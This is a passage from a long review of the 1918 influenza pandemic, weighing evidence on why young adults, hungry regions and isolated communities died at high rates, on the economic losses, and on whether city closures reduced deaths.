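| 1847 | 71 | H1N8 | H only |
| 1889 | 29 | H3N8 | Neither |
| 1900 | 18 | H1N8 | H only |
| 1918 | 0 | None | No earlier infection |

People born between these dates differed in which virus they caught first. Worobey and colleagues assume that half of all seven-year-olds have already had influenza when a new strain arrives. Half of those born in 1882 would then have caught the older H1 virus first, so 36-year-olds in 1918 should have had protection between that of the old and 29-year-olds. The resulting curve closely matches the excess deaths by age.

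The evidence for this history is indirect, because nobody had recovered an influenza virus from before 1918 when Worobey and colleagues wrote. Blood samples taken decades later show that people born around 1889 were the most likely to have antibodies against H3 and N8. When an H3 virus caused the 1968 pandemic, people born before 1900 had considerable protection and those born later did not. Recent bird flu infections show a similar effect. H5N1, whose H protein is related to H1, has killed mainly younger people, whose first exposure was to an H3 virus. H7N9, whose H protein is related to H3, has killed mainly older people, whose first exposure was to H1 or H2. Since the two viruses killed opposite age groups, age alone cannot explain the deaths. *Pandemic Paradox* also reports that people born around the 1957 pandemic had higher mortality in the United States and Mexico when H1N1 spread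 in 2009.

Some steps in the argument are much weaker. Very old people died less often from influenza in 1918 than in 1911–1917. Worobey and colleagues use the virus of 1830 to explain this low mortality, but they identify that virus partly from the low mortality itself. It is also uncertain whether influenza caused the 1889 pandemic. *Candidate historical events for the emergence of Human Coronavirus OC43* reviews the possibility that a coronavirus caused it. Researchers have found coronavirus antibodies in the teeth of people born between 1864 and 1894, but cannot tell which coronavirus infected them or when.

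The theory also depends on an H1 virus having circulated among people from about 1900, giving teenagers in 1918 some protection. This conflicts with Taubenberger and Morens's conclusion that the 1918 virus entered humans whole, from a bird-like source. *Is Antigenic Sin Always “Original?”* (Gagnon, Acosta and colleagues, 2015) reopened the question of whether such a virus existed. Children may have had low death rates in 1918 even without that protection, since those aged 5 to 15 also had low death rates in the 1889 pandemic and in the years just before and after 1918.

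If an H1 virus did circulate, most people aged 28 should have been exposed to it too. Worobey and colleagues suggest that their first infection may have misdirected their later immune response, or that many had never caught the newer virus. An average of 6.6 percent of working-age adults now catch seasonal influenza each year. At that rate, 36 percent would avoid it for 15 years, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

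An older explanation is that young adults died because their strong immune systems overreacted and damaged their lungs. Laboratory animals infected with the reconstructed 1918 virus show a violent inflammatory response. But as *Back to the Future* notes, none of those animals had ever had influenza, whereas most adults in 1918 had. Worobey, Cox and Gill (2019), in *The origins of the great pandemic*, also ask why deaths would peak at age 28, since people of that age do not have markedly stronger immune responses than 18-year-olds. The two explanations can be combined. McAuley, Kedzierska and colleagues (2015), in *Host Immunological Factors Enhancing Mortality of Young Adults*, suggest that past infections shaped the harmful response, which would be consistent with deaths peaking among people born in a particular year. Nobody has tested this by first infecting animals with the viruses that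 circulated before 1918, because those viruses are lost.

Wartime crowding explains less of the high death toll among young adults. *Secondary Bacterial Infections Associated with Influenza Pandemics* suggests that army camps put people aged 20 to 40 at greater risk. At Camp Devens, a quarter of the troops had influenza within a month, and 17 percent of those developed pneumonia. Crowding probably made camps deadlier by spreading bacteria as well as the virus. But neutral countries had the same age pattern. In Denmark, where total mortality did not visibly rise in 1918, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues still found a spike in deaths among people aged 15 to 59. *Higher prevalence of pulmonary macrothrombi in SARS‐CoV‐2 than in influenza A* reports a W-shaped age curve among 411 influenza victims in Zurich, of whom 38 percent were women.

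Tuberculosis was common and had damaged many adults' lungs before they caught influenza. *The Relationship between Tuberculosis and Influenza Death during the Influenza (H1N1) Pandemic* examines it as a possible cause of the excess deaths, which it places at ages 25 to 35. People with active tuberculosis died of influenza more often than others, but the disease does not readily explain the sharp peak in deaths at age 28.

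Tuberculosis casts doubt on the common belief that the pandemic killed healthy young people as readily as sick ones. Wissler and DeWitte (2023), in *Frailty and survival in the 1918 influenza pandemic*, tested that belief on the skeletons of 369 people from Cleveland, Ohio. Illness and injury can leave new bone on the shin. During the pandemic, the risk of dying was 2.76 times as high for people with fresh growth as for those whose growth had partly healed. However, only five people who died in the pandemic months had fresh growth, and some of the dead had other diseases. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.94 to 8.08, so the data are compatible with no difference in risk.

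### Income, hunger and the Indian provinces

Death rates differed even more between countries than between age groups. In *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality* (2006), Christopher Murray and colleagues calculated excess mortality for every country with good death records from 1918–1920. The highest rate was more than 30 times the lowest, and income per head accounted for a large part of the variation. This is strong evidence that poor countries fared worse, but it does not show why. Poorer countries also tended to have more hunger, more crowded homes, more disease of other kinds and fewer nurses, any of which could have made pneumonia more likely or more deadly. The study also probably left out most of the poorest countries because it required good records.

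National income cannot explain the differences within British India. Excess deaths per 100,000 people ranged from 4,000 to 6,660 in the western provinces, compared with 2,290 in the United Provinces in the north, 600 in Burma and 470 in Bengal. The western rates were roughly 7 to 14 times those in Burma and Bengal, although all of these provinces were poor. Unregistered deaths may distort the comparison, but Bengal's officials would have had to miss about nine in ten excess deaths for its true rate to match the west's.

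Hunger is the most likely reason some places lost far more people. India's famine regions had the highest influenza mortality in 1918, according to earlier research reviewed in *Body Size and Risk of Death During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* (van Doren, Steele and colleagues, 2025). Historians have also linked malnutrition to influenza deaths in Mexico, Egypt, Iran and Italy. The link is plausible because, in experiments, mice short of protein clear influenza more slowly and die of it more often. But it is not known how hunger raised mortality in 1918, and some of the excess deaths in the famine regions were probably not due to influenza. Differences in earlier immunity don't obviously explain the pattern, because the first wave reached India through Bombay, so western India should, if anything, have been better protected by the autumn.

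### Western Samoa and Alaska

Some of the highest death rates occurred in isolated communities, whose isolation seems to have made them more vulnerable once the virus arrived. Western Samoa lost about 22 percent of its people, while neighbouring American Samoa kept the virus out by quarantine and had no influenza deaths.

In Alaska, mortality ranged from about 1 percent in some regions to 38 percent in others. The worst-hit settlements were all on the Seward Peninsula in the west, with estimated mortality of 55 percent in Wales, 58 percent in Nome and 90 percent in Teller. In many villages the survivors were mostly children. Alaska Natives accounted for 83 percent of all recorded deaths in the territory from 1918 to 1920.

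Worobey and colleagues attribute losses on this scale to a lack of earlier exposure to influenza. People who have been infected with even a poorly matched strain usually retain some protection, and *Prior immunity helps to explain wave-like behaviour of pandemic influenza in 1918-9* argues that recent seasonal flu gave many city dwellers temporary immunity. The ages of the Alaskan dead partly fit this explanation. Mortality among non-Natives peaked at ages 25 to 29, as it did elsewhere, at 112 deaths per 10,000, while among Alaska Natives it peaked at ages 40 to 44, at 618 per 10,000. People who had missed the 1889 virus would not be expected to show the peak around age 28 that is linked to it. But nobody has direct evidence of which influenza strains these communities had been exposed to, and the survival of so many village children suggests that children had some protection even without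 earlier infection.

Isolation also affected care. When almost everyone in a community falls ill in the same week, few people are left to fetch water, food or fuel, and some may die who would have survived with simple nursing. High mortality in a remote village therefore does not prove that immunity was low. Tarantola, Horwood and colleagues suggest in *Host and viral genetic diversity can help explain mortality* that inherited differences may also have contributed to deaths in the Pacific. This remains conjecture, and the lack of immunity and nursing can explain such heavy losses without it.

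Van Doren and colleagues examined the death records of 2,724 adults who died in Alaska between 1917 and 1925 and whose height and weight officials had noted. They calculated each person's body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) and compared deaths from influenza and pneumonia with deaths from tuberculosis, circulatory disease, nervous disease, and violence or accidents. During the pandemic, the odds that a death was from influenza or pneumonia were 7 percent higher for each additional unit of body mass index, after allowing for region, age, sex and ethnicity. They found no such relation in other years.

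The data include only people who died, so this does not show that heavier Alaskans were more likely to die of influenza. Tuberculosis causes weight loss, so influenza victims may look heavy only because they are being compared with people who died of tuberculosis. Over the whole period, the average body mass index was 24.7 for people who died of influenza or pneumonia, 21.9 for tuberculosis, and 25.4 for violence and accidents. Van Doren and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but point out that the comparison group for the other years also included tuberculosis deaths. Many weights ended in 0 or 5, which suggests that officials estimated them. Body mass index alone also explained hardly any of the variation.

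Region and ethnicity mattered far more than weight. During the pandemic, the odds that a death was from influenza or pneumonia were about nine times as high in western Alaska as in the southeast, a gap that did not exist in other years. Alaska Natives had nearly three times the odds of non-Natives, but they also had more than twice the odds in ordinary years. Poor health, hunger and lack of care could produce such a lasting difference without any special weakness against the 1918 virus. Van Doren and colleagues suggest that the loss of land and culture under colonial rule harmed health across generations, partly through inherited biological changes, but this cannot be tested with death records. The records also lack the height and weight of many of the worst-hit people, including 399 Alaska Natives who died of influenza or pneumonia in four places on the Seward Peninsula in November and December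 1918.

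## Output, work and incomes during and after the 1918 pandemic

A disease that kills people between 20 and 40 should damage an economy more than one that kills mainly infants and the old. Estimates of the damage in 1918–1920 range from 1 or 2 percent of a year's output in the United States and Germany to about 15 percent in India. Part of this variation reflects real differences in mortality, and the rest comes from the difficulty of separating the effects of the pandemic from those of the end of the First World War.

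### How influenza reduces output

Influenza can reduce output in six ways. Sick workers stay at home, and the people who nurse them may have to as well. Workers who die have to be replaced. Healthy people avoid shops, trams and workplaces for fear of infection. Authorities close theatres and other places where crowds gather. Firms and households that cannot tell how bad the epidemic will be may put off spending.

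Most of these effects end within weeks of the epidemic, and people may later make the purchases they delayed. Deaths have a lasting effect, but they affect output per head less than one might expect. In a standard economic model where capital earns a third of all income, losing 1 percent of workers lowers total output by about 0.67 percent. Output per remaining worker rises by about 0.33 percent, because each has more land and machinery. A large fall in output per head must therefore come mainly from the other five channels, or from something other than influenza.

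Jopp's *On the Economic Costs of the Spanish Flu Pandemic in Germany* estimates the cost of sick leave alone, using the records of an insurance fund for coal miners in the Ruhr. In 1918, the fund had about 94,000 more influenza cases than normal, lasting 15 days on average. This comes to 3.9 extra sick days for each of its 365,000 members. If each of Germany's 27 million workers lost as many days, the lost wages equalled 0.5 percent of gross national product (GNP). Jopp doubled this to 1 percent by assuming that owners of capital lost as much income as workers did. German GNP fell by 2.7 percent that year, so sick leave would explain about a third of the fall.

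Jopp calls 1 percent a lower bound because the figure leaves out deaths and closures. But the calculation also assumes that nobody made up for the lost days, and mine owners seem to have kept production fairly steady into October by having healthy miners work longer hours. Ruhr coal output fell by three million tons in 1918, almost entirely in November and December, when official working hours were cut. Influenza among the miners had peaked in July and October. The loss from sick leave may therefore have been below 1 percent.

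### The war and the Armistice

The deadliest wave began in late summer 1918, and the Armistice followed on 11 November, so annual figures for 1918 and 1919 mix the effects of the pandemic with those of the war and its end. In a review of the economic research, *The 1918 Influenza Pandemic and Its Lessons for COVID-19*, Beach, Clay and Saavedra (2022) identify this overlap and poor data as the biggest obstacles to measuring the pandemic's effects. The war had cut production of key crops and livestock by 50 to 75 percent in many countries and taken about 3 million men, or 7 percent of the labour force, out of the American economy. It also affected neutral countries, which gained customers or lost trade routes.

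The return of peace was disruptive too. Governments stopped buying war supplies, and manufacturers did not know which contracts would be cancelled or how far prices would fall. A firm that postponed an order in December 1918 was more likely to be worried about contracts and prices than about influenza. Economists have tried to separate the effects of influenza from those of the war and its end by comparing countries with different numbers of influenza and war deaths, by following the American economy from week to week, and by comparing towns within neutral Denmark.

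### Comparisons between countries

Barro and colleagues used their national death rates to estimate the pandemic's economic cost. For 42 countries and every year from 1901 to 1929, they related growth in gross domestic product (GDP) per head to the share of the population that influenza killed and the share that died in combat. Their main result is:

growth = 2.0% − 2.98 × influenza death rate − 17.9 × combat death rate

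Influenza killed an estimated 2.1 percent of the world's population, which implies a fall of about 6 percent in GDP per head. Combat killed 0.47 percent of the population in the average country, which implies a further fall of 8.4 percent. In a similar calculation for 30 countries, influenza reduces consumption by about 8 percent.

These estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall in GDP runs from about 1 to 11 percent. Barro and colleagues describe 6 percent as the loss in the typical country, but that figure is based on the population-weighted death rate, which India raises. The unweighted average death rate of 1.42 percent implies a loss of 4.2 percent. Half of the countries had death rates of about 1 percent or less, which implies a loss of about 3 percent or less.

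Combat deaths are also a crude measure of what the war did to an economy. Denmark and the Netherlands count as untouched because they had no combat deaths, although the war badly disrupted Danish trade. If countries that suffered more in other ways from the war also had more influenza, the regression would attribute some of the war's damage to influenza. The result for consumption makes this more plausible. War lowers consumption more than GDP because governments take a larger share of output, but Barro and colleagues were surprised to find the same pattern for influenza.

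India is the best example for the regression, which predicts a fall of 15.6 percent in Indian GDP per head, close to the actual fall of 14.6 percent between 1916 and 1918. But the regression leaves out the Indian drought of 1918, and in a mainly agricultural country, a failed harvest alone could account for much of the loss.

It is unclear how long the losses lasted. Barro and colleagues tested whether growth was faster than usual in the eight years after the pandemic, as it would be if economies were catching up. Their results are compatible with anything from no recovery to a full one. They found that about half of the loss from the war was permanent.

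They also found that, in a country with the worldwide death rate, influenza raised inflation by 21 percentage points, though prices seem to have fallen back within a few years. After inflation, the return on short-term government debt was 14 percentage points lower. Returns on shares fell by an estimated 28 percentage points, but this figure is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

De Santis and Van der Veken's *Economic expected losses and downside risks due to the Spanish flu* uses the same data to estimate the whole range of growth rates a country might expect at a given influenza death rate. In their non-linear model, influenza can make very bad years worse without changing ordinary years as much. They estimate an average loss of 7 percent over 1918–1920, about 70 percent of it in the first year. In the worst tenth of outcomes, influenza lowered GDP per head in 1918 by a further 19.6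 percent relative to the median. Poorer countries lost 9.8 percent on average and richer ones 4.7 percent.

*Macroeconomic risks across the globe due to the Spanish Flu*, the European Central Bank working paper behind these results, puts the fall in the worst 5 percent of outcomes at 29.1 percent in 1918, 10.9 percent in 1919 and 3.6 percent in 1920. These figures depend on only about six of the 126 annual growth rates for 42 countries over three years. Those years also included revolution in Russia and famine in India. The study gives good reason to think that the losses were very uneven, but it cannot show that influenza caused the deepest falls. Its average of 7 percent does not independently support the estimate of 6 percent, because both come from the same data.

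Summerfield and Di Matteo (2023), in *Influenza pandemics and macroeconomic fluctuations 1871–2016*, used the timing of pandemics in 16 countries to isolate changes in deaths among people of working age. They also found a short-run loss: these deaths pushed GDP below its trend.

### The United States from week to week

Velde (2020), in *What Happened to the US Economy During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic?*, used weekly and monthly records to distinguish events in October 1918, when influenza deaths peaked, from those after the Armistice. Industrial production fell by 20 percent between July 1918 and January 1919, then returned almost immediately to its earlier level. In the recession of 1920–21, production fell by half over 14 months.

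Coal mines provide the clearest evidence of how influenza reduced output. Every week, mine operators told the government how far production was below capacity and why. Labour shortages increased sharply in October, peaked in mid-November and were back to their August level by mid-January. States with more influenza deaths generally lost more coal to these shortages. Production kept falling until April 1919, even after the labour shortages eased, because mines could no longer find enough buyers. Demand was no weaker in states where influenza had killed more people or kept more miners from work, so Velde attributes the lack of buyers mainly to the end of the war and a mild winter.

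Factory jobs in New York State followed a similar course. Employment fell by 4 percent in October, recovered in November, and then fell by another 8 percent between December and June. Regions whose factories had grown the most during the war lost the most jobs afterwards. After allowing for this and leaving out Rochester, an unusual case, Velde found that influenza deaths explained only 1 percent of the variation. That comparison covers just six regions. Across 14 industries in Massachusetts, taking exposure to influenza into account raised the share of the variation explained from 46 to 66 percent. The Armistice was probably the main cause of the slump there too, but the Massachusetts figures are more consistent with a delayed effect of the pandemic than those from New York.

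Many shoppers stayed away from stores for a few weeks. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia reported that the number of customers fell by about a third in October and sales by 30 to 50 percent. By November, merchants expected to more than recover their losses by the end of the year. Mail-order sales rose while sales at clothing and ten-cent stores fell, so some people shopped elsewhere instead of buying less. Tram revenue in San Francisco was down 20 percent in November because of some mix of fear and official closures.

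American business failures kept falling during the epidemic, and in the last quarter of 1918 they reached the lowest monthly totals that the credit agency Bradstreet had ever recorded. These figures do not fit Saunders-Hastings and Krewski's statement that many businesses went bankrupt. Banks increased their lending, and share prices rose by 9 percent between mid-August and the week in October when deaths peaked. In 1920–21, business failures rose to four or five times their earlier level.

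The war may have protected the economy. The federal government was running a deficit of 20 percent of GDP, and the Federal Reserve was lending cheaply to help sell war bonds. Firms had plenty of orders and could afford a bad month. People were also used to epidemics. Beach, Clay and Saavedra count 12 years between 1804 and 1930 in which New York City's death rate rose more sharply than in 1918. A similar outbreak in a weaker economy, or among people less accustomed to infectious disease, could do more damage.

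Some research on the United States finds a longer recession. Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner initially estimated that harder-hit places were still worse off in 1923. Velde doubts this because production recovered quickly and neither firms nor banks showed signs of financial damage that could have prolonged the pandemic's economic effects.

### Denmark

Denmark was neutral and kept unusually good records of deaths and incomes. Dahl, Hansen and Jensen (2020), in *The 1918 epidemic and a V-shaped recession*, compared taxable income per taxpayer in 76 towns from 1904 to 1929. They measured severity by how far each town's influenza death rate in 1918 exceeded its average for 1904–1916. The towns had about 3 excess deaths per 1,000 people on average, and the worst-hit had about 10.

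Average income per taxpayer fell by about 5 percent from 1917 to 1918, and by more in towns with more influenza deaths. Incomes recovered within two or three years. Dahl and colleagues treat 5 percent as an upper bound on the pandemic's effect, because incomes in the worst-hit towns had also grown the most during the war and might have fallen more sharply even without influenza. When they allowed for this, one extra death per 1,000 people reduced annual income growth by less than one percentage point, and one of their two main estimates was not statistically different from zero.

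Unemployment also began to rise too early for influenza to be the only cause. Across 61 industries, it increased in the second half of 1917, almost a year before the disease arrived. In February 1917, Germany had declared unrestricted submarine warfare against ships bound for England, including neutral ones, and this almost stopped Danish sailings across the North Sea. The United States stopped exporting grain and animal feed to neutral countries after joining the war in April. Unemployment was high in November and December 1918, when the epidemic peaked, but not much higher than a year earlier. By the summer of 1919, it had returned to its level before the downturn.

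Taxable income figures leave out some of the people most likely to suffer. Urban workers paid no income tax if they earned less than 700 kroner a year, or 800 in Copenhagen. A family that fell below this limit when its main earner died would drop out of the average instead of lowering it. The figures also exclude the countryside, where most Danes lived. The recovery is therefore well established for urban taxpayers but less so for the poor.

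### Why the estimates differ

Barro and colleagues' estimate of a 6 percent fall in output and Velde's finding of a mild recession look less contradictory when the fall is calculated from each country's own death rate. The table applies the coefficient of 2.98 to influenza deaths alone and compares the result with other evidence.

| Country | Influenza deaths (share of population) | Implied fall in GDP per head | Other evidence |
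|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.31% | 0.9% | GDP fell 3% in 1918, after a downturn that began in 1917 |
| United States | 0.52% | 1.5% | Industrial production fell 20%, then recovered within months |
| Germany | 0.78% | 2.3% | Sick leave cost about 1% of GNP in 1918 |
| India | 5.22% | 15.6% | GDP per head fell 14.6% in 1916–1918, with a severe drought |

For the United States, the regression implies a loss of only 1.5 percent. A sharp fall in monthly output can be hard to see in annual data. If output fell by 10 percent for two months and then recovered completely, the year's total would be just 1.7 percent lower. American GDP per head fell by 12 percent between 1918 and 1921, but Barro and colleagues doubt that influenza was the main cause, since the largest drop came in 1921.

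The annual figures for the United States are also uncertain. Statisticians calculated them years later, and their estimates disagree for this period. Of the three series of American GNP that Velde compares, two peak in 1919 and then fall by 3.5 percent over two years, while the third peaks in 1918 and falls by 8 percent over three years. The results of a study that relies on annual growth rates therefore depend on which series it uses.

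Weekly records can separate the effects of the epidemic from those of the Armistice, but the American records cover a country that lost only about 0.5 percent of its people. They are strong evidence that a death rate that low did not cause a long recession in a booming war economy. The comparison between countries includes places with much higher mortality and supports the view that output fell much further there. It is weaker evidence of how much further, because hunger, war and influenza often occurred in the same places. No rich country lost as much as 2 percent of its people in 1918–1920, so neither method can show what such a loss would have done to an industrial economy.

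### Wages, poverty and returns on capital

If an epidemic kills workers but leaves land, buildings and machinery intact, wages should rise because workers are scarcer, and returns on capital should fall. Karlsson, Nilsson and Pichler (2014), in *The Impact of the 1918 Spanish Flu Epidemic on Economic Performance*, tested this by comparing Swedish regions with different levels of influenza. Returns on capital seemed to fall, but there was no discernible effect on earnings. In regions where the epidemic had been worse, more people entered poorhouses.

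The missing rise in wages is not very surprising, because the same standard model predicts that losing 1 percent of workers raises wages by only about 0.33 percent, which would be hard to detect among the large wage changes of those years. The increase in poverty is easier to explain. When a parent in a poor family died, the survivors lost most of their income at once. Average earnings could stay level despite such losses because they cover only people who still had work.

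American studies found more evidence of the expected effect on wages. Dahl and colleagues report Thomas Garrett's finding that influenza deaths raised manufacturing wages between 1914 and 1919. Elizabeth Brainerd and Mark Siegler found that income per head later grew faster in states with more influenza deaths. This could be because workers had become scarcer and more productive, but Brainerd and Siegler note that incomes may just have been returning to trend after a bad year.

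The military draft makes the wage result difficult to interpret. By November 1918, the armed forces had taken almost 4.2 million men out of civilian work. Influenza killed about 300,000 more Americans aged 20 to 60 in 1918 than normal, or 0.77 percent of the labour force. Because employers lost many more workers to the armed forces than to the pandemic, a small difference in how many men each area sent could change the estimated effect of influenza on wages.

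### People exposed before birth

The best-known claim of lasting economic harm concerns people exposed to the pandemic before birth. Douglas Almond's *Is the 1918 Influenza Pandemic Over?* (2006) used the 1960, 1970 and 1980 censuses to compare Americans born in 1919, many of whose mothers had been pregnant during the autumn wave, with those born in the surrounding years, from 1912 to 1922. If illness during pregnancy did lasting damage, people born in 1919 should fall below the trend for the surrounding years.

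According to the passages quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Lasting Effects of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* (2020), Almond found that children of infected mothers were up to 15 percent less likely to finish high school, and that men's wages were 5 to 9 percent lower. Almond also compared states and found worse outcomes where the epidemic had been more severe, as measured by deaths of mothers in childbirth. The study became standard evidence that poor health before birth can reduce a person's income decades later.

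The comparison works only if children born in 1919 had parents much like those of children born just before and after. In *Re-evaluating the Long-Term Impact of In Utero Exposure to the 1918 Influenza*, Beach, Brown and colleagues found that the fathers of the 1919 children were less likely to be able to read and had lower-status jobs. The children were also more likely to be non-white and born in the South. The war explains much of this. Men the army sent overseas in 1918 tended to be healthier and better off, so those who stayed home and became fathers in 1919 were poorer on average.

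Beach and colleagues matched men who enlisted in the Second World War with their childhood census records. The disadvantage of those born in 1919 shrank once the researchers accounted for parents' circumstances, and became small and statistically insignificant when they compared brothers, who share most of their family background. Outcomes by quarter of birth also did not follow exposure to the autumn wave.

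Almond's comparison between states was no stronger. Beach and colleagues found and corrected two errors in the data, after which only two of the 15 estimates for men showed significant harm. Both were from the 1960 census, while two others, from the 1970 census, showed a significant benefit. None of the 30 estimates for women and non-white people showed significant harm.

Some evidence of an effect on schooling remains. Beach, Ferrie and Saavedra (2018) found in *Fetal Shock or Selection?* that the effect persisted after they controlled for parents' background. They later combined their work with that of the critics in a joint study of enlisted men from 287 cities. Men born in 1919 had less schooling if their city had suffered a worse epidemic, even when compared with their own brothers. But the difference was no longer significant when the researchers compared them only with men born in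 1918.

Sweden is a useful check because it stayed out of the war and sent no fathers overseas. In *The Long-Lasting Influenza*, Helgertz and Bengtsson (2019) used records from 1968 to 2012 to follow Swedes exposed to the flu before birth, and concluded that the long-term effects were "modest in size". Their findings and the American results by city make some lasting harm plausible, but much less than Almond first estimated.

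Even at the original estimate, any lasting harm would have mattered far more to the people affected than to national output. People born in a single year make up roughly one-fortieth of a workforce, so if everyone born in 1919 had earned 7 percent less for life, total wages would have been less than 0.2 percent lower.

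## What closures and quarantine achieved in 1918 and what they cost

In the autumn of 1918, American cities closed schools, theatres and churches, banned parades and public funerals, and isolated the sick. These measures cost some people their wages, but they could protect output by keeping workers healthy. The epidemiologist Richard Hatchett told Scientific American that the usual view had long been that the measures had not worked. The 2006 review *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, National and Community Measures* found little sign that they had. Influenza took hold in Lomé, in British-occupied Togo, even though the authorities isolated patients, halted traffic and closed schools. Closures in Edmonton, Canada, had no obvious effect either. Since 2007, comparisons of American cities have shown that early measures lowered the peak of the epidemic, though their effect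 on total deaths is less certain.

### How the measures work

Closures and bans on gatherings reduce the number of people an infected person meets, and isolation shortens the time that person spends among others. Both lower the reproduction number, R. If R falls from 1.80 to 1.35, ten infected travellers lead to about 200 new infections in the tenth round of transmission instead of 3,600.

Slowing the spread can also reduce the total number of infections. With an R of 1.80, new infections start to fall once 44 percent of people are immune, but those who are already infectious continue to infect others. In a simple model with no immunity at the start, 73 percent have caught the virus by the end. Epidemiologists call the infections beyond the 44 percent threshold overshoot. If measures hold R at 1.35 throughout the outbreak, only 47 percent catch the virus, and the largest share infected at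 once falls from 12 to 4 percent. The city can then reopen safely, because more than 44 percent of its people are immune.

Stricter measures do not necessarily save more lives. If they lower R to 1.1, the outbreak ends after 18 percent of people have been infected, which leaves too few immune to prevent another. When the city reopens, a single infected visitor can start a second outbreak that raises the total infected to about 65 percent. Lifting moderate measures too early has a similar effect. A city can therefore lower its first peak and still lose almost as many people as it would have without measures, though a lower peak leaves more nurses for each patient.

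### Philadelphia and St. Louis

The virus reached Philadelphia's navy yard on a ship from Boston, according to Stetler's *The 1918 Spanish Influenza* (2017). On 28 September, some 200,000 people gathered on Broad Street for a parade to sell war bonds, and within days patients were filling the hospitals, according to the Influenza Encyclopedia. The city took its first measures on 3 October. In *H1N1 and WW1*, Ó Gráda (2024) argues more generally that the war held back measures that would have reduced deaths.

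St. Louis had more time to prepare. Its health commissioner, Max Starkloff, followed the news from Boston in late September and asked doctors to report any cases, according to the Influenza Encyclopedia's *St. Louis, Missouri*. The city cancelled its own bond parade, closed schools and banned gatherings, with the closures and the ban each lasting about ten weeks.

The table uses data from Markel, Lipman and colleagues, in *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic* (2007). They date the take-off of each epidemic to the day excess deaths from influenza and pneumonia passed twice the normal death rate from those causes. Death rates are excess deaths per 100,000 people, and the totals cover 24 weeks.

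| City | Take-off | First measure | First peak, weekly deaths | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 25 September | 3 October | 250 | 748 |
| St. Louis | 7 October | 8 October | 30 | 358 |
| Minneapolis | 6 October | 12 October | 38 | 267 |
| St. Paul | 2 October | 6 November | 56 | 413 |
| Grand Rapids | 2 October | 19 October | 15 | 211 |

Philadelphia's death rate first peaked at more than eight times the level of St. Louis's first peak, but its total death rate was only about twice as high. St. Louis had a second peak later. Philadelphia also had its first case almost four weeks earlier, so the cities' responses were not the only difference between them.

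Minneapolis and St. Paul make a fairer comparison because they are neighbours and reported their first cases on the same day. St. Paul acted almost four weeks later than Minneapolis, and its total death rate was 55 percent higher. But Grand Rapids waited 17 days after take-off and still had the lowest total death rate of the 43 cities that Markel and colleagues studied. Comparing two cities cannot separate the effect of the measures from other causes of the difference in their death rates.

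### The effect on peak and total deaths

Early measures lowered peak death rates, according to studies of larger groups of cities. In 2007, Hatchett, Carter Mecher and Marc Lipsitch compared 17 cities. Those that introduced several measures early had peak death rates about 50 percent lower than the others, according to results quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Public health interventions during the 1918 influenza pandemic* (2007). Markel and colleagues found a median peak of 68 deaths per 100,000 a week in the 21 cities that acted fastest and 126 in the 21 that acted slowest.

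In *Public Health Interventions and Mortality during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, Buckles, Coleman and Price used individual death certificates to study four smaller cities that took no measures that autumn. They compared each with a weighted average of cities in the same state that had similar populations and death rates before September. Without measures, peak death rates were higher by 126 percent in Waltham, 107 percent in Fitchburg, 97 percent in Pittsfield and 19 percent in Hamilton. In the comparisons for Fitchburg and Hamilton, however, measures seem to have delayed some deaths rather than prevented them.

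The timing of second peaks is further evidence that the measures worked. Markel and colleagues found no city where deaths peaked a second time while the first set of measures was still in force. Deaths typically fell after a city imposed measures and rose again after it lifted them. The fall alone is weak evidence, because officials usually acted when cases were rising fast, and an epidemic would soon have peaked anyway. The later rise is harder to explain without the measures. *Early COVID-19 Interventions Failed to Replicate 1918 St. Louis vs. Philadelphia Outcomes* reports that a weaker first wave tended to precede a stronger second one, as expected if more people had remained susceptible.

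The studies disagree more about total deaths. Hatchett and colleagues found about 20 percent fewer deaths in cities that acted early, but with less statistical certainty than for the peak. Martin Bootsma and Neil Ferguson studied the timing of measures in 16 cities in *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic* (2007). They estimated that the measures reduced total deaths by 10 to 30 percent, according to *Modeling influenza epidemics and pandemics*.

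Bootsma and Ferguson also used a mathematical model to estimate how deaths would have changed if cities had timed their measures differently. They judged San Francisco's measures the most effective and estimated that deaths there would have been 25 percent higher without them. Keeping the measures in place from September 1918 to May 1919 might have cut deaths by more than 90 percent, according to Infection Control Today's *Rapid response was crucial containing 1918 flu pandemic*. But San Francisco had the fifth-highest total death rate of the 43 cities in Markel and colleagues' study, so the claim that its measures worked best depends on the accuracy of the model's estimate of deaths without them.

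Barro (2020), in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic*, found a weaker effect on total deaths in 45 cities. Cities with more deaths had more reason to keep measures in place, which can hide the measures' benefit in simple comparisons. Barro therefore predicted the duration of each city's measures mainly from its distance from Boston, where the autumn wave began, since more distant cities had more warning. An extra 47 days of measures, counting each type separately, clearly flattened the peak but reduced total deaths by only about 8 percent, which was not statistically different from zero. Barro's standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from 23 percent fewer deaths to 6 percent more, so the result is consistent with the earlier estimates of a moderate benefit.

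Barro suggests that the measures were too short to prevent many deaths, or that they mostly delayed them. School closures and bans on gatherings lasted 36 days on average. There are also doubts about the data. *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago* (Barry, 2007) objects to Markel and colleagues' account of the measures in those two cities. New York announced a strict quarantine, but Barry thinks the city probably never seriously enforced it. When Barro repeated the main calculations as if New York had taken no measures, the results hardly changed.

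Correia, Luck and Verner (2022), in *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not*, found a larger effect by singling out cities that were both fast and strict. They measured speed by the number of days between take-off and the city's first intervention. For strictness, they added up the days on which school closures, bans on gatherings, and isolation or similar measures were in force, so a day with all three counted as three. They classed a city as fast and strict if it was above the median on both, and 18 of the 46 cities were. On average, those 18 first acted 1.5 days after take-off and accumulated 133 days of measures, while the others waited 12 days and accumulated 56.

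Peak mortality was about 50 percent lower in the fast and strict cities, and cumulative excess mortality was 24 to 34 percent lower. The separate results for speed and strictness depended on how Correia and colleagues set up their calculation, so the firmest finding is for the cities that were both fast and strict, of which there were only 18. Many of these were in the west, where the virus arrived later and may have been weaker. Allowing for longitude and leaving out the westernmost cities did not change the result. The historian Alfred Crosby, whom Correia and colleagues cite, also thought the virus weakened too slowly for a delay of two or three weeks to matter much.

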